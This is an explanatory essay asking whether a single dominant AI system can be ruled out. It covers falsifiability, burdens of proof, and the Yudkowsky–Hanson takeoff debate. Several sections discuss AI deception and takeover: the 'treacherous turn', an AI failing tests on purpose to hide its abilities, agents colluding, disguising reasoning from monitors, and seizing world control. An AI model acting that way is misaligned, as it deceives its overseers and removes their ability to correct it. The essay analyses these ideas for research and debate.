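# Can a Single Dominant AI System (a Singleton) Be Ruled Out, and Who Bears the Burden of Proof?

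## What a singleton is and what it would take to rule one out

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with a single member. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and who holds which territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach, and two singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart to affect each other.

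Very different arrangements fit this description. A democratic world republic and a world dictatorship would both be singletons. So would a superintelligence (an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) if nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom even counts cases with no ruler. For example, a moral code might require its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have joined and can check on one another, outsiders do better by joining too, and the code spreads to everyone. If it is detailed enough to coordinate what the whole world does, it amounts to a singleton. A singleton could also contain as much disagreement as a liberal democracy, and a machine in charge might do so little beyond keeping the peace that people hardly noticed it.

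All these arrangements could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which everyone would gain if all held back but anyone who holds back alone falls behind. But a singleton's mistakes have no outside check. When a state ruins its economy today, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it and better ideas can arrive from abroad. None of this would happen under a bad singleton. Bostrom accordingly allows that singletons may be good, bad or neutral, and whether one could form is a separate question from whether anyone should want it.

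An AI singleton is the narrower case in which the agency at the top is one AI system. A state that used AI to subdue every other state would be a singleton but not an AI singleton, because people would still give the orders. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion partly by this distinction. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower everyone else, and assume that its operators will keep the system under control. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect much the same technical progress but think the operators will lose control. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a state with a decisive advantage could turn the anarchy among states into a hierarchy, but a superintelligence that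 escaped control "might itself become the hierarchy". So an argument that one country will win an AI race supports an AI singleton only if there is also reason to think the country would lose control of its system or hand control to it.

### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it is "more likely true than not".

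Part of his case is historical. People have lived in ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, and if the trend continues, it ends in one unit. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could help it along, though he grants that wider use of cryptography might make a centralised singleton harder to form. The world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, and another catastrophe might persuade people that only a world authority can prevent the next one. A singleton might also form if one agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and used it to stop others from catching up. Once in place, a singleton with good enough security technology might last forever.

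Only some of this bears on AI. The growth of political units and the demand for coordination are, if anything, reasons to expect a government or a treaty order. The breakthrough argument comes closest to supporting a single dominant AI, but the agency with the lead could still be a company or a state. The historical trend is also weaker evidence than it looks, because every political unit in it had rivals or outsiders, and a unit with neither would be new. Bostrom's judgement that the singleton hypothesis is "more likely true than not" covers every kind of singleton over unlimited time. An AI singleton is only one kind, so it cannot be more probable than a singleton in general and may be much less probable. Someone could consistently put the singleton hypothesis at 60 per cent and an AI singleton at 2 per cent.

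### Four senses of "possible"

The claims that an AI singleton is possible, likely or impossible each need different support. The claims of possibility and impossibility are also ambiguous, because "cannot" has several meanings. The first three everyday examples below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012).

| Sense of "possible" | An everyday "cannot" | What would rule out an AI singleton |
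|---|---|---|
| Free of contradiction | A bachelor cannot be married | A proof that the idea contradicts itself |
| Allowed by physics | Nothing can travel faster than light | A law of nature that some necessary step would break |
| Reachable by human technology | Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour | A demonstration that people could never design, build and pay for the machine it needs |
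| Reachable within a stated period | Nobody can build a house by Friday | Evidence that some necessary step will take longer than that |

Each of these senses of "possible" implies the next. Whatever people can reach by 2040 they can reach at some time, whatever they can reach is something physics allows, and whatever physics allows is free of contradiction. The reverse implications don't hold. A proof that an AI singleton is contradictory would therefore rule it out in every sense, while a proof that none will form by 2040 would leave open whether one will form by 2140. Two people can seem to disagree when one calls an AI singleton possible, meaning that no law of physics forbids it, and the other calls it impossible, meaning that nobody will build one this century, even though both could be right.

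Looking for a contradiction in the concept seems the least promising way to rule out a singleton, though much depends on how strictly one reads "any threat". Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, requires a dominant system to have effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. Bostrom elsewhere requires only an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. A stricter condition makes it easier to prove that no system could meet it, but the proof is less reassuring because it doesn't rule out a system that dominates the world without meeting that condition.

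Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but that minimum does not rule out a machine with the brain's computing power. Erasing one bit takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. From this, Takahashi estimates a minimum of roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules for an ordinary arithmetic operation. He puts the human brain at about 10¹⁶ operations a second on 10 watts. At the minimum energy per operation, a machine could match that speed on a hundredth of a watt. Performance far beyond the human level would still take a great deal of energy on conventional digital hardware. When he first published the argument in 2018, Takahashi thought it unclear whether anyone could develop human-level machines at a realistic cost, which is a question about technology and not about physical law.

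Strict proof that something will not happen within a stated period is rarely possible. Ruling it out therefore usually means showing that its probability is low enough to ignore, and how low depends on the stakes.

Something that has not been ruled out also isn't necessarily possible. We rule something out when our evidence excludes it, as seeing rain excludes fine weather. Before chemists had done the right experiments, nobody could rule out that gold had atomic number 78. But on a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, gold could never have had any atomic number but 79, so people were unable to rule out something that had always been impossible. Likewise, if nobody has ruled out an AI singleton, then nobody has shown it to be impossible, but it may still be impossible.

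### The five links

For one AI system to end up on top, five things have to happen:

1. Someone builds general AI, a system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people do.
2. AI becomes far more capable than people.
3. One system gets far ahead of all the others.
4. That system turns its lead into control of the world, on its own account and not as its owners' instrument.
5. The control lasts.

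Some links in this chain are more uncertain than others. On general AI, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that experts now expect this sooner, and that a few researchers think general AI is already here. The later links are harder to judge, and writers do not always keep them separate. For instance, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely, so the definition already includes lasting control. The paper treats the technical possibility of such an advantage as deeply uncertain.

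AI far above the human level is also different from one AI far above the rest, though the two are easy to confuse. Joseph Carlsmith (2021) separates them in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* when he discusses takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far above it. He points out that a takeoff can be fast without being concentrated, because capabilities may rise quickly everywhere while no actor pulls far ahead of another.

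The probability of the whole chain is the product of its links:

P(AI singleton) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

Here each *p* is the probability of a link given that all the earlier ones hold. As an illustration, if every link has a probability of 80 per cent, the whole chain has a probability of about 33 per cent; at 50 per cent each, the result is about 3 per cent. Carlsmith used the same method to estimate the probability that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities of six premises and got about 5 per cent in April 2021, then raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent by May 2022 with the same six premises.

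People forget that the third link is conditional on AI going from human-level to far beyond it within months. In that case, a head start of a few months would matter much more than it does today, so someone who judges the link by today's close competition between companies may set its probability too low.

A sceptic has to break at least one link in every scenario, but it can be a different link each time. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) treats human survival similarly. It starts from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems would destroy humanity, and each survival story is a way for one premise to fail.

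Partial breaks are much easier to find than complete ones. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage would make any lead in AI short-lived. That would break the third link only where rivals can steal and copy faster than the leader advances. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligence. If he is right, one military route to control is closed, but a system might still gain control through persuasion or the economy.

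A break can also be temporary. Takahashi distinguishes an "ecosystem" scenario, in which limits on performance stop every system before it can dominate, from a multipolar one, in which treaties or other outside factors stop them. A singleton is out of reach in the ecosystem scenario, but in the multipolar one it could still form if the balance of power shifted or a treaty failed. Such a treaty may still be well worth having.

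Other dangers would remain even if the chain were completely broken. For Carlsmith, the main risk is that humanity permanently loses power "at the hands of one AI system, or many". He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have little say in a world that no single human rules. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen without a takeover or a plot. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of national output for over a century. If AI does the work, that money stops going to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that gain from the change can then use their wealth to shape policy in its favour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway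 Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk that no single agent or event causes.

This danger is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. A long stall in AI progress would weaken these scenarios, but it would also weaken the second link in the case for an AI singleton.

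### Prior probability, likelihood ratio and burden of proof

Since strict proof is scarce on either side, much of the dispute is about how to weigh partial evidence. A prior probability is how likely a claim seems before a given piece of evidence is seen. In a town where it rains one day in ten, someone who wakes with the curtains closed should put the chance of rain at about 10 per cent. Priors are harder to set for events without precedent. Someone who starts from the long growth in the size of political units that Bostrom describes will give a singleton a higher prior than someone who starts from the fact that no agency has ever ruled the world, though both are looking at the same history.

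A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move the prior. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If a neighbour takes an umbrella on 80 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry ones, seeing her with it has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of rain. Multiplying prior odds of one to nine by 4 gives odds of four to nine, or a probability of about 31 per cent. If she carried the umbrella every day, the ratio would be 1 and seeing it would not change the odds of rain.

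A burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence for a claim. Until that evidence is supplied, the other side may keep its default position. For example, a shop may refuse a refund until the customer produces a receipt, even if the clerk thinks she is probably telling the truth. Someone who calls an AI singleton impossible is making a claim, and so is someone who calls one likely. Either may owe the other evidence, but settling who owes it would not make either claim more probable.

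## Can claims about a singleton be tested?

Neither side can meet a burden of proof unless some observation would count for or against its claim. The philosopher Karl Popper (1959) explained in *The Problem of Induction* why observation settles some claims only one way. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, because the next one may be black, but a single black swan proves the claim false.

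The asymmetry comes from how much the claim covers. Nobody can confirm "All swans are white" by inspection, because it covers every swan anywhere, past and future. Finding one black swan proves "There is a black swan", but no search can refute it, since there may be one somewhere nobody has looked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives a similar example, "Unicorns exist".

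Popper therefore described testing as a search for refutations. Scientists deduce a prediction from a theory, preferably one that the currently accepted theory contradicts, and compare it with what they observe. A failed prediction refutes the theory, while a successful one lets it stand until the next test. He denied that success makes a theory probable, because any rule for getting from observations to probabilities would need its own justification, and so on without end. One can accept the asymmetry without going this far. Someone who reasons with likelihood ratios can say that each white swan makes "all swans are white" slightly more probable and that a single black swan refutes it.

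"An AI singleton is impossible" has the same form as a law of nature. For example, the conservation of energy implies that nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine, and one working machine would refute the law. "An AI singleton is possible" is closer to the unicorn claim. In the table, "possible" means allowed by physics.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
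| An AI singleton is possible | One forms | No observation by itself, only a well-tested theory that excludes one |
| An AI singleton is impossible | No number of years without one, only a well-tested theory that excludes one | One forms |
| One will form by the end of 2050 | One forms by then | 2051 begins without one |
| One will form eventually | One forms | No wait, however long, only an event that ends every chance of one, such as the end of intelligent life from Earth and all its machines |

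The formation of a singleton would refute the claim that one is impossible, but no event could refute the claim that one is possible. Only a claim that a singleton will form by a given date is certain to be settled by waiting. Bostrom's singleton hypothesis gives no date, so it belongs in the last row of the table.

A bare claim that something exists can become testable when a theory describes that thing in more detail. Chemists failed to find element 72 until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties, so that they knew what to look for. Someone who claims that an AI singleton will form could likewise make the claim testable by describing how it will form and what people will see as it forms.

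### What observers could miss

Even the formation of a singleton is hard to observe. By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, including threats that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose one AI system has controlled every army and power station for ten years and has defeated every challenge. A successful rebellion in the eleventh year could still show that the system never had the ability the definition requires. On a strict reading of the definition, then, no observation could confirm that a singleton has formed, so none could refute the claim that one is impossible.

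People can avoid this problem by agreeing in advance on a looser criterion, for example that no state, company or other AI system has managed to defy the system for five years. Popper (1962), in *Science*, demanded the same of psychoanalysts, who he thought had never agreed which observations would refute their theory.

The other difficulty is that a hostile singleton might leave nobody to record it, or might control what the survivors wrote down. Anyone who checks whether AI has killed everyone will find that it hasn't, however dangerous AI is, so human survival so far is poor evidence of safety. Records of how fast AI improves, how far ahead the leader is and how AI systems behave don't have this problem, because people can collect them before a singleton emerges.

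Bets have the same problem, because nobody can collect winnings after a catastrophe. Two commenters on an Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's (2025) essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* worked out a way around this. The sceptic would pay the believer $1,000 immediately, while money was still useful. The believer would pay back $2,000, adjusted for the growth of world share prices, if by the end of 2034 AI had neither killed everyone nor made money pointless.

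The same sceptic put the chance that one agent will dominate all others within ten years below 0.001 per cent, and called the figure a guess. Ten years without such an agent would do little to support that estimate. A forecaster who put the chance at 5 per cent would also have given this outcome a 95 per cent probability, so the likelihood ratio between the two forecasts would be only about 1.05.

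### The charge of unfalsifiability

Popper arrived at his standard in Vienna in 1919, after noticing that some theories could explain anything. He later gave the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. A follower of the psychologist Alfred Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, made the risky prediction that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Hardly anyone would otherwise have expected this, and photographs without the shift would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that confirmations should count only when they come from risky predictions.

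In a November 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues, three co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes no testable predictions about the AI systems that would come before a superintelligence. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute claim that AI systems built with anything like present methods will develop strange preferences of their own and, once they are more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory supported by evidence, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They call a theory that makes no testable predictions about earlier systems "functionally unfalsifiable".

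The word "functionally" matters because the book's thesis could, in principle, be tested by building a superintelligence with present methods and seeing whether anyone survives. The complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no safer test that could be run first.

Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence. Millions of people use AI every day, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily companies would make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, yet have always found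 their theory compatible with new developments.

This criticism is in tension with itself, because if friendly chatbots count against the theory, then the theory is falsifiable. Popper thought that psychoanalysis had never been testable, but that some of Marx's predictions were testable and failed, after which Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to save it. If Barnett and colleagues are right about the history, the pessimists' case is more like Marxism than psychoanalysis. The pessimists could repair it by saying now what they would accept as a refutation.

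The essay is about AI motives and human extinction, so only parts of it apply to singletons. The dispute over strange preferences mostly doesn't apply, because a singleton could have human-like preferences, or good ones. Neither does the discussion of extinction, because a singleton might leave everyone alive. But an AI singleton does have to take control on its own behalf, so evidence that AI systems reliably do what their owners want would weaken that part of the argument, though it would have little bearing on whether one system can get far ahead.

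Anyone who expects one system to end up on top should be able to say what we would see as that outcome approaches. Yudkowsky and Soares separate the time before AI is able to kill everyone from the time after, and say that safety methods must work on the first try once AI crosses that line. Barnett and colleagues object that there is a long range between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, couldn't easily be shut down, but it couldn't easily take over the world either. The speed at which AI moves through this middle range matters more than whether the range exists. If AI systems spend years there, people will be able to watch a potential singleton gaining power while they can still act, but they may not if one system crosses the range in weeks.

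### Replies to the charge

One commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues argues that some dangers follow logically from what a very capable system would be like and cannot appear in weaker ones, so it is silly to dismiss them because no one has observed them. This is fair, but a valid argument is only as well supported as its premises, and people can check a premise such as "one system's improvements will not spread to its rivals." Another commenter points out that AI doesn't need alien preferences to be dangerous, because a superintelligent person with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous. The case for concern therefore depends less on guesses about machine psychology.

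In a line-by-line commentary on the essay, S.K. notes that no known AI system could survive without people or take over, so a system that tried would gain nothing. Peaceful behaviour is therefore about equally likely whether the pessimists are right or wrong (a likelihood ratio close to 1). This seems the best of the replies, though it also means the pessimists cannot yet claim much support from behaviour.

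S.K. adds that rejecting the pessimists' argument needs support too. A critic would have to show that extremely powerful AI is impossible, that people can make it safe by testing weaker versions, or that safety carries over easily from one version to the next. As support, Barnett and colleagues say that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw problems and fixed them. But all those models were too weak to take over, so we can't tell from them what happens when a system is strong enough. The mathematician Olle Häggström uses the term "vulgopopperianism" for treating one of two untested claims as established because nobody has refuted it.

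Another reply is that steady progress in AI might give little warning of a singleton, because AI might have a tipping point like one in human evolution. A commenter says early humans were cleverer than other species but not more powerful than all of them together, until a jump in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* spread across the globe. The comparison is loose, since a species is not a single agent and people took many thousands of years to spread.

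Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't prove its case, but that it is far too early to conclude the sceptics are right. The open questions are how hard it is to give AI the goals people want, whether a hostile system would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. Kraus suggests that billions of people, and perhaps billions of capable AI agents, might stop any single agent from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI agents to collude instead. Collusion would be bad for people, but it would produce an AI singleton only if the agents came to act as one system.

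Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes a fictional AI, Sable, that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, when its training ends. Sable then steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. The problem was still open when Kraus reviewed the book in December 2025. If Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that any AI able to prove the hypothesis would promptly seize power, a real AI that proved it without doing so would refute them. But they meant Sable as an illustration, so such an AI would not show that they were wrong.

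### The treacherous turn

An AI is hardest to test when it may be hiding its goals or abilities. Bostrom argues that good behavior in a closed, simulated environment, even over many trials, would not show that a new AI is safe to release. In his view, a clever enough AI with unfriendly goals would behave well until it was too strong to stop, and then turn against people. He calls this change the "treacherous turn". The AI might even fail difficult tests on purpose to hide its abilities.

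Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's reasoning about AI with the way sceptical theists defend belief in God. William Rowe imagined a deer suffering in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. He argued that because the suffering seems to serve no greater good, it probably serves none, and that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow it. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems" to "probably is" because people know too little to judge what reasons God might have. Bostrom similarly argues that people know too little about an AI's plans to infer that it is safe because it seems safe.

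Critics of sceptical theism say it leads to moral paralysis. On this view, someone who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree could not know whether a rescue would prevent some greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may create a similar problem, though only for beliefs about AI. If an AI can hide its intelligence, perhaps Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing system Watson was already superintelligent and waiting to act.

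One could take this as a reason to reject Bostrom's idea. People rightly expect the sun to rise tomorrow although no number of past sunrises proves it will, and perhaps they should trust well-tested machines in the same way. Or one could accept the idea and conclude that all AI research should stop, which goes further than Bostrom does. Danaher doesn't choose between these responses. He also lists differences between Bostrom's argument and the theist's. God is supposed to be unlimited in power and knowledge. The theist has to explain apparent evil, while Bostrom has to explain apparent goodness. And a God who made everything would leave evidence everywhere, while testers see an AI only in an artificial setting, which Danaher counts as a reason for more suspicion.

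The value of good behaviour as evidence of safety depends on how often a treacherous system would fail a test. If it never fails, it is as likely to pass as a safe system, so passing is no evidence of safety. If a treacherous system fails one test in ten, a safe one always passes, and the tests are independent, the treacherous system has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, chance of passing twenty tests in a row. Twenty passes would then have a likelihood ratio of about 8 in favour of safety.

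Good behaviour is worthless as evidence only if the AI is a perfect deceiver, and an AI is unlikely to start out as one. Bostrom allows that there may be a brief moment after an AI first thinks of deceiving its makers and before it hides this from them. If abilities grow gradually, many systems should go through a stage where they try to deceive people but do it badly. Frequent clumsy attempts across a long series of increasingly capable systems would therefore support the theory, and
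their absence would count against it.

Researchers can estimate how often deceptive systems reveal themselves by training a system to hide a goal and measuring how often testers find it. They can also study a system's internal workings, or use cheap AI models to monitor its messages and memory, as Kraus suggests. Bostrom expects a clever enough system to disguise its thinking as well, so all these methods may become less reliable as AI improves. S.K. thinks the most advanced systems can probably already tell when they are being tested.

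A low test score can't refute the claim that one system is secretly far ahead of its rivals, because the system could be underperforming on purpose. But controlling the world would also take computers, electricity, money and people's cooperation. These are harder to hide than a skill, so they may be better to watch than test scores.

### Predictions from the 2008 debate

From 2008 to 2013, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how AI would take off, in blog posts and, in 2011, in person. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself and become far smarter than anything else within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected AI systems, their owners and the wider economy to speed up together, with no single system able to do all the work alone.

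Nobody can score those main predictions yet, but both men also took positions on smaller questions, some of which now have answers. A reasonable way to score those positions is to ask whose readers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
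| Will AI arrive before computer copies of scanned human brains? | Yes | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky |
| Can developers easily reuse in one AI what another has learned? | No | Yes, as designs become more alike | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI spread to others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Which matters more, better algorithms or more computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power, together with stored knowledge | Hanson |
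| Can AI do without most human knowledge? | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Does progress come from a few deep insights or many small ones? | A few | Many | Unclear |

Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, had enough computing power to run a mind about as smart as a human's. But AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the current wave of AI in 2012, succeeded largely because its makers used graphics chips to train a much bigger network. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every six months.

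Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. Developers still train most large models from scratch instead of moving knowledge between them, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. Researchers in 2008 might also have got a long way with today's algorithms on the hardware of the time. Both men have also reconciled awkward evidence with their views. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that AI can do without human knowledge. Hanson thought it meant little, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could progress quickly. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, seem to favour Hanson on the same question.

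Hanson did better on the questions that bear most on a singleton. If knowledge and improvements spread easily and progress needs a great deal of hardware, it is harder for one system to leave the rest behind. Yudkowsky did better on which kind of AI would arrive first. The record therefore counts somewhat against a sudden, local takeoff. But people made nearly all the improvements in that record, and Yudkowsky's prediction is about what happens when AI improves itself. That prediction is only starting to be tested, as AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies. The best systems remain close rivals.

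Yudkowsky has also argued that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps towards it. This is sometimes true, as when someone predicts that a beginner will lose to a chess champion without predicting any of the moves. But that confidence is based on thousands of earlier games between strong and weak players, and nobody has a comparable record of AI takeoffs.

Each view does forbid some things once AI systems do most of the research on AI:

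| What to watch | What a sudden, local takeoff forbids | What shared growth forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the best system and the next | A lead of a few months that stays the same for years | A lead that grows from months to decades of progress within weeks |
| Spread of improvements | Rivals matching every major advance within months, year after year | A series of major advances that work only in the system that found them |
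| Need for hardware | Progress that never outpaces the supply of new chips | A system with little hardware overtaking others that have far more |
| Economic gains | Many independent companies growing together long after AI far surpasses people | One project outgrowing the rest of the world economy |

These entries are inferences from the two positions, and both sides would have to agree on exact figures before checking the evidence. If the predictions in the shared-growth column held for a decade, a sudden takeoff would look much less likely. A singleton could still form later, for instance if one system conquered its rivals or merged with them.

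### Whether an unfalsifiable claim is false

An unfalsifiable claim can still be true. "There is a black swan" is unfalsifiable, and there are black swans. Popper used falsifiability to separate science from everything else, but he thought unfalsifiable claims could be meaningful and important. He observed that nearly all scientific theories grew out of myths. Empedocles, for example, had a theory of evolution by trial and error more than two thousand years before Darwin. But Popper did not think evidence could scientifically support an unfalsifiable claim.

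By this standard, "an AI singleton is possible" and "one will form eventually" are unscientific, but that doesn't make them false. "One will form by 2050" is scientific but hasn't been tested yet. "An AI singleton is impossible" is also scientific if people agree beforehand on what would count as one. But each year without a singleton tests that claim only weakly until somebody builds a system that could plausibly become one.

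## Who has to prove what

Observation is unlikely to settle the main claims about an AI singleton soon. Meanwhile, believers and sceptics can each say that the other side owes the proof. *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation* (2010) reports a complaint by Gaskins, who has written on how lawyers use burdens of proof, that more and more public argument takes the form "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong".

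People who disagree about the burden of proof sometimes mean different things by it. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* separates a duty to have evidence from a duty to present it. Anyone who believes that dinosaurs are extinct should have good evidence but doesn't need to present it in casual conversation, while someone who denies it can expect to be asked why. When truth is the only aim, both sides need equally good evidence, though asking one side to go first may save time.

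Four rules for assigning the burden are common:

1. Whoever asserts something must prove it.
2. Whoever claims a departure from the normal course of things must prove it.
3. Rival hypotheses start level, and both sides must give evidence.
4. Whoever's error would cost more must prove their case.

On the singleton question, these rules give different answers.

### Whoever asserts must prove

In *Burden of Proof*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (1988) illustrates this rule with a customer who says she left a dress at the dry cleaner's but has lost the receipt. The cleaner has no record of the dress, so the judge rules for the cleaner.

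Walton holds that when two people defend opposite claims, each has a burden of proof, but when one person only doubts the other's claim, the whole burden falls on the person making it. So a sceptic who is only unconvinced that an AI singleton will form doesn't have to prove anything, but a sceptic who asserts that a singleton is impossible has to support that claim.

Stronger claims also carry a heavier burden of proof. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide those who expect AI to transform society into a "strong" camp, who think this transformation is inevitable, and a "weak" camp, who think it is likely. They find the burden on the strong camp formidable. They place Bostrom in the weak camp because his forecast depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and he says neither is guaranteed. Someone who thought a singleton was inevitable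 would have to show that no accident, treaty or rival could prevent it.

The philosopher William Lycan has a similar rule for claims of impossibility. Anyone who calls something impossible when it isn't obviously so "owes us an argument". This supports the claim that an AI singleton is possible, but mainly in the weakest sense, that the idea contains no contradiction. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* calls Lycan's rule very controversial if it lets people believe in a possibility without evidence. The rule is easier to accept if it means only that people who believe in a possibility need not argue further until somebody gives a reason against it.

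A weakness of the rule "whoever asserts must prove" is that who has to prove what depends on wording. "No AI will dominate the others" sounds like a denial, but nearly the same claim can be worded as an assertion, "rivals will always keep up with the leader." Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, recall a dialogue by George Berkeley in which Hylas intends to keep believing in matter until someone gives him good reasons not to. Philonous replies that whoever affirms must prove. Both assume that only one of them has to prove anything, which Dare and Kingsbury think is usually a mistake.

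### Whoever departs from the normal course must prove

An established view has often survived many tests, so a new one needs evidence to catch up, but people can easily demand too much. In the early 1980s doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. From 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported evidence that a bacterium was responsible, and most of the profession dismissed it. The US National Institutes of Health accepted antibiotics as the standard treatment only in 1994. Dare and Kingsbury conclude that a consensus is a useful summary of the evidence behind it, but not additional evidence.

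It isn't clear what the normal course is for a singleton. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) challenges the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this is an extraordinary claim and so needs extraordinary evidence. In his view, its supporters owe "many excellent reasons" to expect such growth, and it isn't enough to show that the growth is physically possible or that nobody has ruled it out. Until they do better, he thinks people should give the hypothesis a low probability, though he does not call it impossible.

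Thorstad calls a claim "extraordinary" if it has a low prior probability. With that definition, the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence follows from probability theory. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999 to reach 50 per cent, while someone who starts at 1 in 5 needs a ratio of only 4. The prior remains in dispute. Thorstad gives reasons to expect that rapid growth would slow down, rather than simply declaring the prior low, and so takes on a burden of proof himself.

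His argument applies most directly to a singleton that forms through a sudden leap in intelligence. Someone who expects one system to win slowly, by buying up or conquering its rivals, can assume less extreme growth but has to explain why the rivals wouldn't catch up or band together in time.

### Karnofsky's answer

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, accepts in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but he thinks transformative AI within a few decades is less extraordinary than it sounds. By "transformative AI" he means AI powerful enough to create a qualitatively different future, and in particular AI that could do essentially all the work needed to speed up science and technology. He puts its probability at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two-thirds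 by 2100.

Many people's first reaction is that this is too wild to believe. Karnofsky suggests they have in mind some simple way of looking at the matter that makes it improbable. For example, a founder may have good arguments that her company will be the next Google, but hardly any start-ups turn into Google. Each such view supplies a prior, and he goes through several.

One argument starts from the number of centuries humans have existed, which is somewhere between 500 and 50,000. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that this century is the most important one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky prefers a starting point of about 1 in 1,000, because civilisation could plausibly begin to spread across the galaxy in one of the next 1,000 centuries. His own estimate is roughly a hundred times higher, and he concedes that this leaves him with a burden of proof.

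An Open Philanthropy report derived another prior almost entirely from how much effort had gone into AI and the fact that nobody had yet succeeded. Its best guesses for the probability of general AI were 8 per cent by 2036, 13 per cent by 2060 and 20 per cent by 2100. Moving from 20 per cent to Karnofsky's two-thirds requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8. Starting from 1 in 1,000 would require a ratio of about 2,000.

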